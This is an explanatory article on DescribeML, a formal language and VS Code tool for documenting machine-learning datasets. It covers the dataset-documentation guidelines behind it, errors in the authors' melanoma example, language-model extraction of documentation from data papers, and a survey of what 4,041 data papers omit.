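# Jordi Cabot and DescribeML, a language for documenting machine-learning datasets

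## What problem was DescribeML meant to solve?

DescribeML is a small formal language for recording what a machine-learning dataset contains, how people gathered and labelled the data, and whom the data may harm. Labelling an item means attaching the answer a model should learn, such as "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. The language comes with a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Joan Giner-Miguelez, Abel Gómez and Jordi Cabot created it at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya in Barcelona.

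Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot first described the language in a July 2022 preprint, *A domain-specific language for describing machine learning datasets* (2022). A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a formal language made for one kind of task, in this case describing datasets. That October they demonstrated the tool in Montréal at MODELS, a conference on model-driven engineering, under the title *DescribeML* (2022). Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2023) published a longer paper, with the preprint's title, in the *Journal of Computer Languages*. Their short paper on the tool, *DescribeML* (2023), went online in September 2023 and appears in the 2024 volume of *Science of Computer Programming*. Giner-Miguelez, the first author throughout, also wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, supervised by Gómez and Cabot. In it, Giner Miguelez (2024) presents the language as a basis for part of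 Croissant, a metadata format that major search engines have adopted.

Cabot works in model-driven engineering, a branch of software engineering. In 2012 he and Martin Gogolla published a guide to the Object Constraint Language, a notation for stating rules that a design must satisfy. He held a post with the Catalan research institution ICREA when the preprint appeared, and had moved to the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology by the time of the tool paper.

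Model-driven engineers first describe a thing in a formal notation, with fixed terms and fixed links between them. They call this description a "model", which is unrelated to a trained machine-learning model. Programs can then check the description for mistakes and generate other things from it, such as code, tests or a manual. For example, an engineer can describe a bank account and the rule that its balance may not fall below an agreed limit, and a program can write the code that checks the balance against that limit. DescribeML applies this method to datasets. The creator describes the data once, and a program can then detect a missing entry or produce a web page from the description.

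### How gaps in the data become faults in the model

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues motivate the work with two cases, one of which is facial analysis. If a dataset has few darker-skinned faces, a model trained on it may be less accurate for darker-skinned people. There is good evidence that commercial systems fail in this way. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial programs that classify people by gender. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were as high as 33%.

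The other case is a language dataset gathered from Australian speakers, which could make a model less accurate for users in the United States because the two groups speak differently. This example is plausible, but it has much less evidence behind it than the first. The preprint cites *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* by Bender and Friedman (2018), who did not test it. They cite earlier studies in which language software, including speech recognition, worked better for people who resembled those in the training data. They also imagine a hospital in Abuja that adopts an American system for spotting outbreaks from tweets. One component of the system was trained only on edited US and British English, so it discards most local tweets as "not English".

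The problems with these datasets are who is missing from them and where the rest of the data came from. Each photograph or recording can look fine on its own, so a developer can only learn about these problems if somebody wrote them down.

### What the guidelines ask

By 2022 several groups had proposed what to write down. The best known proposal is the datasheet. In electronics every component, however simple, comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and Gebru and colleagues wanted the same for every dataset. They drew up questions for seven stages in a dataset's life, from the motive for making it to its maintenance after release. Among other things, a creator has to explain:

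- for what purpose the dataset exists, and who paid for it
- whether it is a sample of something larger, and if so how representative the sample is
- whether the people in the data agreed to its collection and use, and whether they can change their minds
- for which tasks nobody should use it.

People choosing a dataset can use the answers to learn whether it suits their purpose. The dataset's creators should read all the questions before they collect anything, so that they have a chance to notice a problem while they can still change the plan.

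Bender and Friedman's data statements cover only language data and include more detail about the people who produced and labelled it. A statement should give the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position, and much the same for the annotators, since their backgrounds affect how they perceive what they label. It should also name the exact variety of the language, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto rather than just "English". Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a statement takes two to three hours if the information is already available.

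In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed a label for datasets, based on the ones on food packaging. Their prototype has seven modules. People write some, such as the one on provenance (where the data came from), and software can ideally produce others, such as basic statistics and charts of how two columns vary together. Another module compares a column with an outside source such as a census. The prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. In the team's anonymous online survey, 74% of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model.

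Good guidelines alone did not produce good documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the descriptions of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. The descriptions most often covered how to use the data, and had very little on how it was created or who would maintain it.

### What happened when practitioners filled in a datasheet

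*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of why. The researchers studied 14 people from four teams at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and a project manager. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write *Datasheets for Datasets*. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed each participant about how they documented data. They then sent each participant a 15-page Word form with all 51 datasheet questions to answer about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed everyone again afterwards.

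Most participants in the study by Heger and colleagues wrote very little, and only one of the 11 completed datasheets they analysed had consistently detailed answers. Participants tended to answer the opening yes-or-no part of a question and skip the request to elaborate. Five saw no task that their dataset should not be used for. Participants who did not know an answer usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague for help.

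Some of the questions were hard to answer for the datasets participants chose. Datasheets were meant for datasets that rarely change, and the researchers had asked for datasets of that kind, but ten of the 14 participants chose data that arrived continuously. They struggled to say how many items it held or over what period it had been collected. Others had merged several datasets and could not tell which one to describe. Participants also wrote for themselves and their own teams, without explaining terms that outsiders would not know.

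Datasheets exist largely to prevent harm, and the researchers were most troubled that participants did not see this connection until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. Participants wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should. Time was part of the reason. "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one data scientist said.

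Participants wanted drop-down menus, questions that disappear when they do not apply, links to the tools they already used, and automation wherever possible. One engineer wanted datasheets to be "as machine readable and structured and automatable as possible", so that people could search and analyse them in bulk.

That is close to a specification for DescribeML, but the preprint of July 2022 does not cite the study, which had appeared only a month earlier. The tool paper does cite it, and presents the editor's hints and automatic drafting as answers to the difficulties the study describes. The study offers limited support, since all 14 participants worked for one company. Heger and colleagues also warn against treating it as an evaluation of datasheets, because they gave participants every question at once, in a Word file, without the advice on when to answer each one.

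### The argument for a formal language

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues accept what the guidelines ask for but object to the form. Datasheets are written in prose, so two creators who answer the same question will use different words, write at different lengths, and sometimes put the answer under different headings. A patient reader can still compare the two datasheets, but in 2022 a program could not do so reliably. As a result, nobody could search a thousand datasheets for skin images labelled by senior doctors, or find the datasheets with no answer about consent.

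The tool paper names two existing formats that programs could read, the Data Documentation Initiative and the Data Catalog Vocabulary, and notes that they leave out what the machine-learning guidelines cover. The preprint also reviews existing domain-specific languages for machine learning. Some describe neural networks, and one is for specifying ethical requirements for training, but the authors found none that described datasets as the guidelines proposed. They therefore created a new language with a fixed place for each subject they took from datasheets, data statements and the Nutrition Label, and left the comparing and checking to programs.

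Joan Giner-Miguelez, then a PhD student, made the case most plainly in "Data is the new code", a post signed "Joan Giner" on the blog Modeling Languages shortly before the Montréal demonstration. With structured descriptions, Giner-Miguelez writes, a developer could compare melanoma datasets by type of camera, by the expertise of the people who took or labelled the images, and by balance of skin colour. A team building for a particular population could look for language data from that population. A hospital that cannot release patient records could publish a precise description, and researchers elsewhere could repeat an experiment on similar data. These uses were still prospects at the time. The post also wrongly says that Bender "demonstrates" the loss of accuracy from Australian speech.

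Other researchers have since come to the same view of free text. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites *Open Datasheets*, a December 2023 proposal for machine-readable documentation co-written by Wortman Vaughan. For *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers expanded a set of 18 datasheet fields to more than 50. They found no existing dataset that suited their work, because most lacked even basic information, and the shortage of machine-readable records made searching harder. They then put their datasheet in a machine-readable format.

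Language models can now extract facts from prose, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes systems that do this for dataset documentation. This weakens one step in the argument, the claim that programs cannot work with free text. A formal description is still needed, because an extraction program needs a list of fields to fill, and somebody has to decide what belongs on the list.

### What fixed fields might lose

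Gebru and colleagues had reasons for choosing prose. They worded every question to discourage yes-or-no answers, said the list was not a checklist, and wrote that making a datasheet "is not intended to be automated". Creators who have to explain in full sentences how they found their subjects may realise that their method was poor, whereas a menu makes it easier to pick an option without thinking about it further.

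When Gebru and colleagues tried out drafts with product teams, they also found that teams were likely to avoid legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other stages. DescribeML partly reverses this. It groups bias, privacy, sensitive data and social impact under one heading, "social concerns", although a creator can link each concern to the gathering or labelling step that gave rise to it.

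Miceli, Yang and colleagues did fieldwork at two data-processing companies and interviewed thirty data workers and computer-vision practitioners. They want documentation to show matters that are even harder to fit into a menu, such as the unequal power of those who commission labels and those who produce them. Bender and Friedman imagined one possible future in which a professional association makes data statements compulsory, with standard fields so that programs can analyse them. Researchers then create fewer new datasets, because reusing an old one and copying its statement is easier, and papers from under-represented regions decline. Bender and Friedman advised the field to use data statements widely before standardising them.

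These objections are serious, but Heger and colleagues found evidence against the idea that open questions make people reflect. Their participants mostly gave one-line answers to open questions. Prose seems to work well when someone writes it carefully. Heger and colleagues report an experiment by Karen Boyd in which engineers who received a datasheet with their data raised ethical problems earlier and more often than those who did not. But Boyd had written that datasheet herself, and a busy product team might not have produced one as good.

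Heger and colleagues suggest that software extract simple metadata and attach existing approvals, while people answer the questions about harm, because automating those would defeat the purpose of asking. Although DescribeML is a formal language, it comes close to this division. A dataset's creator records a concern by picking its type from a short list and then describing it in ordinary sentences. A program can therefore find every dataset with an entry under "bias" and identify the columns the entry concerns, but a person still has to read the entry to know whether its author gave the concern any thought.

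## How does DescribeML describe a dataset?

A DescribeML description is a text file of entries, each under a heading. It follows a metamodel, a formal list of the concepts a creator can use and the permitted links between them. In the 2022 preprint, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues divide the metamodel into three parts: metadata, composition, and provenance and social concerns.

### The three parts

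The metadata part holds general information, such as the title, version, release date and licence. Creators explain why the dataset exists under three headings: its purposes, the tasks a model should learn from it (such as classifying images), and the gaps it should fill. They can also list past, recommended and discouraged uses. Other entries name the authors, funders and maintainers and describe how the maintainers will update the data. A funder can be public, private or mixed, and creators can add the grant number.

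The composition part covers the data itself. Creators declare one or more "data instances", which here means kinds of record, so a whole collection of skin photographs can be a single instance. Each instance has attributes, like the columns of a table. Creators can give the mean and standard deviation of a numerical attribute, and the most common value or the share of each category for a categorical one. Quality metrics cover matters such as completeness (how much of the data is filled in), outliers and unreliable labels. Creators can also note that two attributes vary together, or compare one with an outside source such as national statistics. They can use the Object Constraint Language to write consistency rules that every record should satisfy.

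Dataset creators choose which statistics to include. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues give the example of gender, for which many statistics are irrelevant but the share of each gender may be very important. Some developers need a balanced dataset, while others want an unbalanced one because they are training a model for one community.

The third part describes how people gathered and labelled the data. For each process, creators can describe the team, including whether it was internal, external or crowdsourced, and its members' demographics, such as age and gender. They can also record the instructions the team received. The description of a gathering process also includes its sources, each with a note on its noise, such as a sensor's tolerance. This part also covers the social concerns, each with its type and description.

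A DescribeML file differs from a form mainly in the links between its entries. Every attribute, process and issue has a name that other entries can use to refer to it. A column of labels can link to the process that produced it, a process to the social issues it gave rise to, and an issue to the columns it affects. In a prose datasheet, the same facts may be several pages apart, and the reader has to connect them. With DescribeML, a developer who doubts a column can follow the links to see who filled it in.

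### The melanoma example

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues demonstrate the language on a dataset from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset's 33,126 magnified photographs of skin lesions from 2,056 patients on three continents. In DescribeML, the photographs form one data instance, called skinImages.

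The label is an attribute named "benignant_malignant", and its entry points to a labelling process named "DiagnosisLabel". The entry for that process points back to the attribute, describes the team as senior medical staff, and lists the requirements they followed. The bias has an entry of its own under social concerns, which begins like this:

```
Social Issue: skinColorRepresentative
  IssueType: Bias
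  Related Attributes: ImageId
```

A short description follows, which states that the dataset does not represent darker skin types well. The entry for the gathering process at Melanoma Institute Australia, one of the contributing centres, includes the same issue. The bias is therefore linked to how the photographs were collected, not to the labelling. This makes sense, because the doctors who made the diagnoses did not decide which patients came to the clinic.

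The link to "ImageId", the identifier of each photograph, is less informative, but the dataset probably had no better column. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration's *Official dataset of the SIIM-ISIC Melanoma Classification Challenge* (2020) lists the information supplied with each image, which includes the patient's sex, age and lesion site but not skin colour.

The bias probably exists. Rotemberg and colleagues warn that large collections like theirs tend to under-represent darker skin, because some populations have lower rates of melanoma and some have poorer access to care. Models trained on such images could miss melanomas in darker skin or report ones that are not there. At the Medical University of Vienna, which supplied some of the images, most patients in the programme were fair-skinned and of European descent. However, Rotemberg and colleagues do not report how many images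 show darker skin.

### Errors in the authors' own description

The preprint wrongly gives the distribution of the label as 88% benign and 12% malignant. Rotemberg and colleagues counted 584 melanomas in the 33,126 images, or 1.8%, so 12% is almost seven times too high. It doesn't match the share of patients with at least one melanoma either, which was 20.8%. The error would matter to a developer because a program that called every image in this dataset benign would be right 98% of the time. A developer who expected such a program to be right only 88% of the time might be pleased with a model that scored 95%.

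The account of the labelling is also misleading. It begins "Medical staff visualizing images", which suggests that doctors made the diagnoses from the photographs, but histopathology, the laboratory examination of tissue, confirmed every melanoma label. Two experts also checked photographs for mistakes, in sets of 30 that shared a diagnosis, and the team removed 2.7% of the images reviewed. Most benign labels have weaker support. The hospitals labelled 31,118 lesions benign without a tissue sample, because experts agreed or because the lesion had not turned malignant over six months or more.

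The description in the preprint has two smaller problems. It gives the data's completeness as 100%, but Rotemberg and colleagues list 527 lesions whose site on the body is unknown. It also has a categorical attribute called "ageGroup", whose most common value is "40-50", and a consistency rule that "ageGroup" must be at least 0. A range such as "40-50" is text, so comparing it with zero makes no sense. The rule would work on the original data, which records each patient's approximate age as a number.

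Some of the description was only meant as an illustration. For instance, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compare the patients' ages with official population figures that they call hypothetical. But they present the 88% and 12% as the actual ratio of diagnoses in the dataset. They may have corrected these errors from the preprint in their 2023 journal paper.

### What the tool can check

None of these mistakes breaks the grammar of the language. The editor can check that entries have the right form and that every reference points to something the creator has declared. For example, if a creator mistyped "DiagnosisLabel" in the entry for the label, the editor could report that no such process exists. But it can't check who labelled the images, or whether a figure should be 12% or 1.8%.

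A program could have caught one of the errors by checking the consistency rule about "ageGroup" against the attribute's type, since the two do not fit. But Giner-Miguelez and colleagues say in the preprint that their tool did not yet parse these rules. Users needed a separate parser, which the team planned to build in later. They do not mention consistency rules in the later tool paper.

In an independent review, *Bridging MDE and AI* (2023), Rädler, Berardinelli and colleagues searched five databases for work that applies model-driven engineering to AI and kept 18 of 1,335 candidate studies, including the 2022 conference paper on DescribeML. They found that four of the 18 mentioned constraints for validating a description, and the DescribeML paper was not one of them. That paper is short, so this is weak evidence about the tool itself, but it fits with what DescribeML's developers say about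 the rules.

A program could catch the wrong percentages by counting the labels in the data. As future work, the tool paper proposes generating tests from a description to confirm that the dataset still matches it, which would be most useful for datasets that keep growing. Such tests would expose the 12%, but not a false statement about who labelled the images, because nothing in the image files or the table would contradict it. Someone would have to check that by asking the hospitals or reading their records.

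DescribeML's grammar also lets creators omit a dataset's purposes and tasks, and the attributes related to a social issue. A file is therefore still valid if its creator records a bias without linking it to any column. This is reasonable, since people might fill a compulsory field with something meaningless. But it means that the links, the language's most useful feature, depend on the creator's diligence.

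### The editor

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues built the tool with Langium, a toolkit for creating text-based languages. They wrote a grammar that specifies which entries may appear, in what order, and which are optional. Langium generated the editor's basic functions from this grammar, and the team programmed the more specialised ones.

On the project's GitHub page, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues explain that a creator starts by selecting a data file in CSV, a simple format for tables. The tool's preloader then reads the file and drafts a description. It lists the columns, works out whether each is numerical or categorical, and calculates statistics. For a categorical column, these are the share of each value, the most common value and the completeness. From the melanoma labels, the preloader would have calculated the 1.8%.

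The creator has to write the entries on the dataset's purpose, the people who labelled it and the harm it might do, because the table doesn't contain this information. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) suggests that language models could fill in some of these entries. The editor suggests completions and shows hints drawn from datasheets, data statements and the Dataset Nutrition Label. An outline beside the text shows the structure of the whole description.

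When the description is valid, the creator can export it as a web page. The page includes markup from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages to search engines. Google Dataset Search uses this markup to find datasets. Croissant also builds on Schema.org. Most of the other systems that Rädler and colleagues reviewed generate working code, such as a program that trains a model. DescribeML only translates the description into another format, although its developers hoped it would one day generate code for loading and handling the data.

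Giner-Miguelez and colleagues released DescribeML under the permissive MIT licence. The GitHub page offers version 1.2.1, a minor update to the tool paper's version 1.2.0. Development seems to have slowed or stopped after the paper came out. As of October 2024, the team had not changed the public code since 15 September 2023, three days after the paper went online. By then, 27 GitHub users had starred the project and three had made their own copies. People can install the extension without doing either, so these numbers only roughly indicate how many use it.

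### The test on three datasets

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues tested whether the language could express what real documentation contains by using it to describe three well-known datasets: the melanoma images, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and the Gender Inclusive Coreference dataset. Researchers use the last one to study gender bias in coreference programs, which work out who or what a word such as "she" refers to.

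The authors worked from the creators' documentation and from the data. They asked whether the language had a place for everything in the documentation, and whether the documentation contained enough to fill every part of the language. They report that the language could express all of it. The documentation, on the other hand, lacked important information in all three cases:

- The coreference and film datasets lacked relevant statistics and quality metrics, so the authors analysed the data by hand to supply them.
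- The film dataset had an incomplete account of how its creators gathered the reviews.
- The melanoma dataset had too little detail on social concerns to be of practical use.

For both the film reviews and the melanoma images, the creators had put essential details of what the data contained in their explanation of how they gathered it, where a reader might not think to look.

This is encouraging evidence that the language is broad enough, but the test was easy. Cabot and his colleagues selected datasets that researchers had already discussed in the literature on documentation, or that differed in origin and composition. The language draws on that literature, and the Nutrition Label's creators had used the melanoma data as an example. It would be stronger evidence if the language could describe equally well, say, a continuous stream of company data, the kind that most participants in Heger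 and colleagues' study chose.

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues also judged the results, and they knew the language better than anyone, so the test cannot show whether a hospital's data team would understand the entries, how long the team would take to complete them, or whether two people would describe the same dataset in the same way. They call the evaluation preliminary and planned to continue it with machine-learning practitioners in production settings. The tool paper reports no test with users.

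Cabot and his colleagues also believe that a visible gap in the description will prompt a dataset's creators to fill it. This is plausible, but the three datasets provide no evidence for it, since the people who filled the gaps were not the creators. The errors in the melanoma description point to a different risk. Even people who designed the language and cared about documentation entered a wrong figure in a field that looked complete.

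### How a recorded bias can help with fairness

Suppose a hospital with many dark-skinned patients wants a model to detect melanoma. If the hospital finds the entry on skin colour, it can choose a different dataset, collect more photographs, or test the model on its own patients before relying on it. In the post on Modeling Languages, Giner-Miguelez also suggests generating fairness reports from the descriptions.

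The preprint's description file recommends the melanoma data for detecting melanoma and lists no discouraged uses. But Rotemberg and colleagues advise caution in applying models trained on these images to the world's population, since the images come from specialised referral centres. The file records this bias under social concerns, so the hospital would miss it if its program searched only the discouraged uses.

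The DescribeML entry records the bias in a form that a program can find, but it adds little to the warning Rotemberg and colleagues had already published. To measure the bias, someone would have to label the photographs by skin type, count them, and compare a model's error rates for each group. A model trained on the same photographs will make the same mistakes whether or not a description exists.

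A missing bias entry may mean that the creators looked for bias and found none, or that they never looked. A developer who filtered out every dataset with a recorded bias could therefore favor those whose creators were least careful. Until creators also record which checks they made, descriptions are more useful for learning about a dataset's known problems than for ranking datasets by fairness.

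## Can a program write the documentation, and what do dataset papers leave out?

DescribeML's preloader can count the labels in a table, but it can't determine who assigned them. That information is often already in a data paper, a peer-reviewed article whose main purpose is to describe a dataset. Many scientists publish one, as Rotemberg and colleagues did for the melanoma images. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot built a program that reads data papers and extracts the facts a structured description needs. They then ran it on thousands of papers to see which facts were missing.

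### How the program works

The team explains the method in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*. The program looks for 23 kinds of information under seven headings, which closely follow DescribeML's categories. To find out who labelled a set of images, for example, it goes through these steps:

1. It splits the paper into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model also rewrites any tables as prose, since details such as the annotators' ages may appear only there.
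2. It compares the question with every passage and retrieves the passages closest in meaning.
3. A language model answers the question, with instructions to use only the retrieved passages.
4. The program searches again, this time with the answer in place of the question, and the model adds any details it finds in the new passages. This repeats until the new passages no longer improve the answer.
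5. The model classifies the team as internal, external or crowdsourced.

For questions about funding, the model first lists the funders, and the program then asks for each one's grant number. Scientists in some fields call the gathering of data "collection" and those in others call it "acquisition", so the program counts which word a paper uses most and puts that word in its questions.

The team restricted the model to the paper's own text to keep it from making things up. The one exception is whether a funder is public or private. Authors rarely mention this, so the model answers from its general knowledge.

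Giner-Miguelez and colleagues released the program as a free tool called DataDoc Analyzer. The tool also produces a completeness report. It uses a smaller language model to classify each answer as either containing the information or being only a statement that the paper lacks it.

### The test on 12 data papers

The team tested the method on six papers from *Scientific Data* and six from *Data in Brief*, two journals that publish datasets from many sciences. The 12 included the melanoma paper, a collection of emotional speech in Quechua, and photographs of mosquitoes on human skin. At least two team members described each dataset by hand. The program then described it twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and once with Google's Flan-UL2, and at least two team members judged the answers.

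GPT-3.5 was right 81.21% of the time and Flan-UL2 69.13%. Each total is the plain average of the seven headings:

| Heading | GPT-3.5 | Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 88.64% | 71.46% |
| Contributors | 97.22% | 86.11% |
| Distribution | 55.56% | 47.22% |
| Composition | 88.89% | 80.56% |
| Gathering | 70.83% | 58.33% |
| Annotation | 81.25% | 63.26% |
| Social concerns | 86.11% | 77.02% |

The results vary even more within the headings. GPT-3.5 was right about the authors and funders in all 12 papers, but about the licence in only one. Data papers contain little about the data's licence, and the models tended to confuse it with the article's own licence. They also sometimes gave the authors' university as the place where the data came from, and the publication date as the time. In nearly all the hallucinations that the team analysed, the models gave information that was in the paper but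 didn't answer the question.

A company that wants to know whether it may use a dataset would therefore get little help from a program with 81% accuracy. The overall score also overstates how well the program extracts facts, because the researchers counted a correct "not stated" as a success. GPT-3.5 scored 100% on plans for withdrawing a dataset, but data papers almost never mention such plans, so it probably earned most of that score by answering "not stated". Such answers are useful for spotting gaps, but they are easier than extracting a fact. The sample was also so small that a single answer could change the accuracy for one kind of information by eight percentage points, and the people who graded the answers had designed the method.

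### What newer models can do

Both models are now obsolete. The most relevant recent test is *CroissantMiner*, published in October 2026 with Giner-Miguelez as a co-author. The researchers had 24 systems fill in the 30 fields of a Croissant record from a paper, and scored them on 88 papers about machine-learning datasets. The top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1.

This doesn't mean that models have got worse since GPT-3.5. The new test gave no credit for a correct blank, while an invented answer scored zero and lowered the average. The drafts for the test's answer key offer a better comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the records for 102 papers, and 22 volunteers checked every entry, including the blanks. They judged the entry fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings, close to the old 81.21%, though the papers and fields were different.

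People who check a draft may also be inclined to accept it. The researchers made a second answer key for ten of the papers, this time starting from drafts by GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930. Many fields seem to have several acceptable answers, and the volunteers kept the one in the draft.

Licences are still difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 on them and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.59. Only 24% of the 102 papers state the data's licence, so the correct answer is usually that none is given. The errors also resemble those of 2024. The volunteers' most common complaint about the drafts was an incomplete answer (43%), followed by information in the wrong field (19.5%). Invented information accounted for 9.7%.

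*CroissantMiner* also casts doubt on the second step of the older method, the retrieval of passages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a system that first selected passages scored 0.566, the lowest of the five designs the researchers tried with that model. Reading the whole paper at once scored 0.709 and cost about 13 cents per paper. The passage-selecting system chose passages mainly by section heading, so it was not a copy of the 2024 program, but it probably scored poorly because the model never received some of the relevant passages, a problem that applies to both systems. It left blank 12.9% of the responsible-AI fields that a paper did document, compared with 2.4% for the model that read everything.

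Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested how well ten language models could write "cards", short structured summaries of a dataset or a model, from papers alone. All ten did worse on dataset cards than on model cards. On average they filled in fewer than half of the entries on ethics and maintenance that the reference cards contained. The reference cards also drew on code repositories and Hugging Face pages, but giving a model those extra sources barely improved its results. Language models also wrote and edited the reference cards, and people checked only a sample of 100, so the test may miss faults that all the models share.

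Other researchers start from the data instead of a paper. *AutoDDG* (2025) presents a system that summarises a table's contents and has a language model turn the summary into a readable description, mainly to help people find datasets. In *Less Is More?* (2026), Gan, Das and colleagues had four small models describe 252 datasets from London's open-data portal. Giving the models column names as well as the title often made the descriptions worse, and adding sample rows only partly reversed the decline, though larger models might do better.

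### What 4,041 data papers leave out

An extraction program can only find information that is in the paper. To see how much papers include, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, ran their program with GPT-3.5 on 4,041 data papers from the same two journals, published between 2015 and mid-2023. They recorded only whether each kind of information was present, so even a vague sentence counted. The figures here are from this preprint. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *Scientific Data*, one of the two journals surveyed.

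Almost all the papers explain what the data is for (97.2%) and how the authors collected it (97.4%). Only 8.14% give generalization limits, meaning the uses or populations for which the data is unsuitable. Among papers about people, 12.35% mention social concerns such as bias or privacy. Just 17 papers (0.42%) mention how the authors will maintain the data.

The few papers that do state limits describe problems that readers could not easily guess from the data files, and readers of the other papers may be missing similar ones. The paper on a dataset for controlling robotic hands reports that two of the amputees had room for only ten electrodes, and that three asked to stop early because of fatigue or pain. A climate dataset comes with a warning against using it to study trends near the US borders with Mexico and Canada, because many weather stations there did not cover the whole period.

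Authors are getting better at this, but slowly. The share of papers with limits rose from 3.3% in 2016 to about 12% in 2022.

The overall figure of 8.14% may overstate how often data papers in the two journals include limits. Limits appear in 12.37% of the papers from *Scientific Data* but in only 0.68% of those from *Data in Brief*. *Data in Brief* had published three times as many data papers as *Scientific Data*, but it made up only 1,492 of the 4,041 in the sample. If the journals were weighted by their actual output, the share of papers with limits would be under 4%.

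The preprint gives inconsistent figures for the share of papers with labelled data whose authors explain how they validated the labels. One is 45.80% and another is 30.46%. Elsewhere it says about 41% of such papers mention no method, which would mean 59% do. The separate figures for the two journals are 39% and 9.75%. The combined figure can't be higher than 39%, so 30.46% is probably the right one.

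### How reliable are these figures?

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues checked about 1% of the sample by hand. The program was right about the presence of limits and social concerns in 94.59% of cases, and about tests with machine learning in 97.30%. It did worse at recognising whether a dataset had labels (83.78%), because it mistook steps such as counting organisms under a microscope for labelling. It was least accurate on label validation (72.22%).

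If only 8.14% of papers state limits, a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 92% of the time, so 94.59% is only a small improvement. The percentages fit a check of 37 papers, of which about three would have stated limits. The program could have missed two of those three and still scored 94.59%. To know how many limits it overlooks, the team would need to check many more papers that contain them.

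If the program did miss two out of three, the true share of papers with limits would be about 24%, so most papers would still leave them out. The 8.14% figure is less reliable than that general finding. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues recommend using their data only to study statistical trends.

### Do submission rules explain the gaps?

For comparison, the team ran the program on 232 papers published from 2021 to 2023 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The track encourages authors to attach documentation based on guidelines such as datasheets. 90.95% of the papers had an attachment, and the team included these attachments in the analysis.

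| Information present | Two journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization limits | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Maintenance | 0.42% | 53.88% |
| Profile of the people in the data | 64.15% | 37.6% |
| Profile of the collecting team | 3.91% | 2.59% |
| Profile of the annotators | 3.56% | 2.20% |

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that authors document what the submission rules ask for. Both journals ask for what nearly every paper contains, such as the data's purpose or origin. The difference between the journals offers some support too, since *Scientific Data* recommends a "Usage Notes" section, and the program found relevant paragraphs there in 61.12% of the journal's papers that state limits.

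The rules probably matter, but the comparison with NeurIPS can't show how much. Researchers who submit to NeurIPS build datasets for machine learning and are more likely than a soil chemist to know the literature on bias. The program may also work better on their papers, because the answer in a datasheet comes directly after the question and should be easier to retrieve than a remark in the middle of a methods section. Differences in date explain little, since the journals reached only about 12% for limits in 2022. A better test would compare papers from one journal before and after it changed its rules.

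The last two rows of the table count against a simple version of the theory. Guidelines such as datasheets also include questions about who collected and labelled the data, but NeurIPS papers gave this information even less often than journal papers. The team acknowledges that recommending the guidelines was not enough here.

How strictly one defines a profile also matters. In *CroissantMiner*, 43% of the 102 hand-checked papers had something on the annotators' demographics, far more than 2.20%. But for one well-known test of language models, "Graduate and undergraduate students" counts as a full answer in the answer key. That gives the annotators' education but not their age, country or native language. The two studies nearly agree on maintenance plans, which leave less room for interpretation: 51% of the *CroissantMiner* papers include one, compared with 53.88% at NeurIPS.

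### What the team asks of journals

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues recommend that journals extend the submission rules they already have, since authors are used to following them. Journals should ask authors:

- which uses they advise against, and which limits come from the design of the dataset, its sources or its labelling
- who took part in each stage, with their number, demographics and qualifications, and the pay range of any crowdworkers
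- what instructions the annotators received, which tools they used and how anyone checked the labels
- who maintains the data, how to report an error, and when the maintainers might withdraw the dataset.

They also want authors to fill in the Montreal Data License, a template that sets out what others may do with the data in machine learning. This would address the program's worst result, because a licence in its own field can't be confused with the article's. For maintenance, they suggest letting authors update a data paper as the dataset changes, as some journals already do for papers about software.

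Ideally, journals would collect the answers in a structured format such as DescribeML or Croissant when authors submit the paper. The authors still know the answers then, so no program has to guess them later. But fixed fields don't guarantee complete answers. The team compared publishers' funding records with the papers' acknowledgements and found that the records left out some funders, even though authors have good reason to report who paid for their work. The team therefore wants journals to keep analysing the text as well.

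The preprint's own data statement follows much of this advice. It lists Giner-Miguelez as the maintainer, describes how to report errors, and states that the three authors collected the data themselves in Spain and Luxembourg. It also states they have no schedule for updates.

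## Has the work reached the standards and laws now in force?

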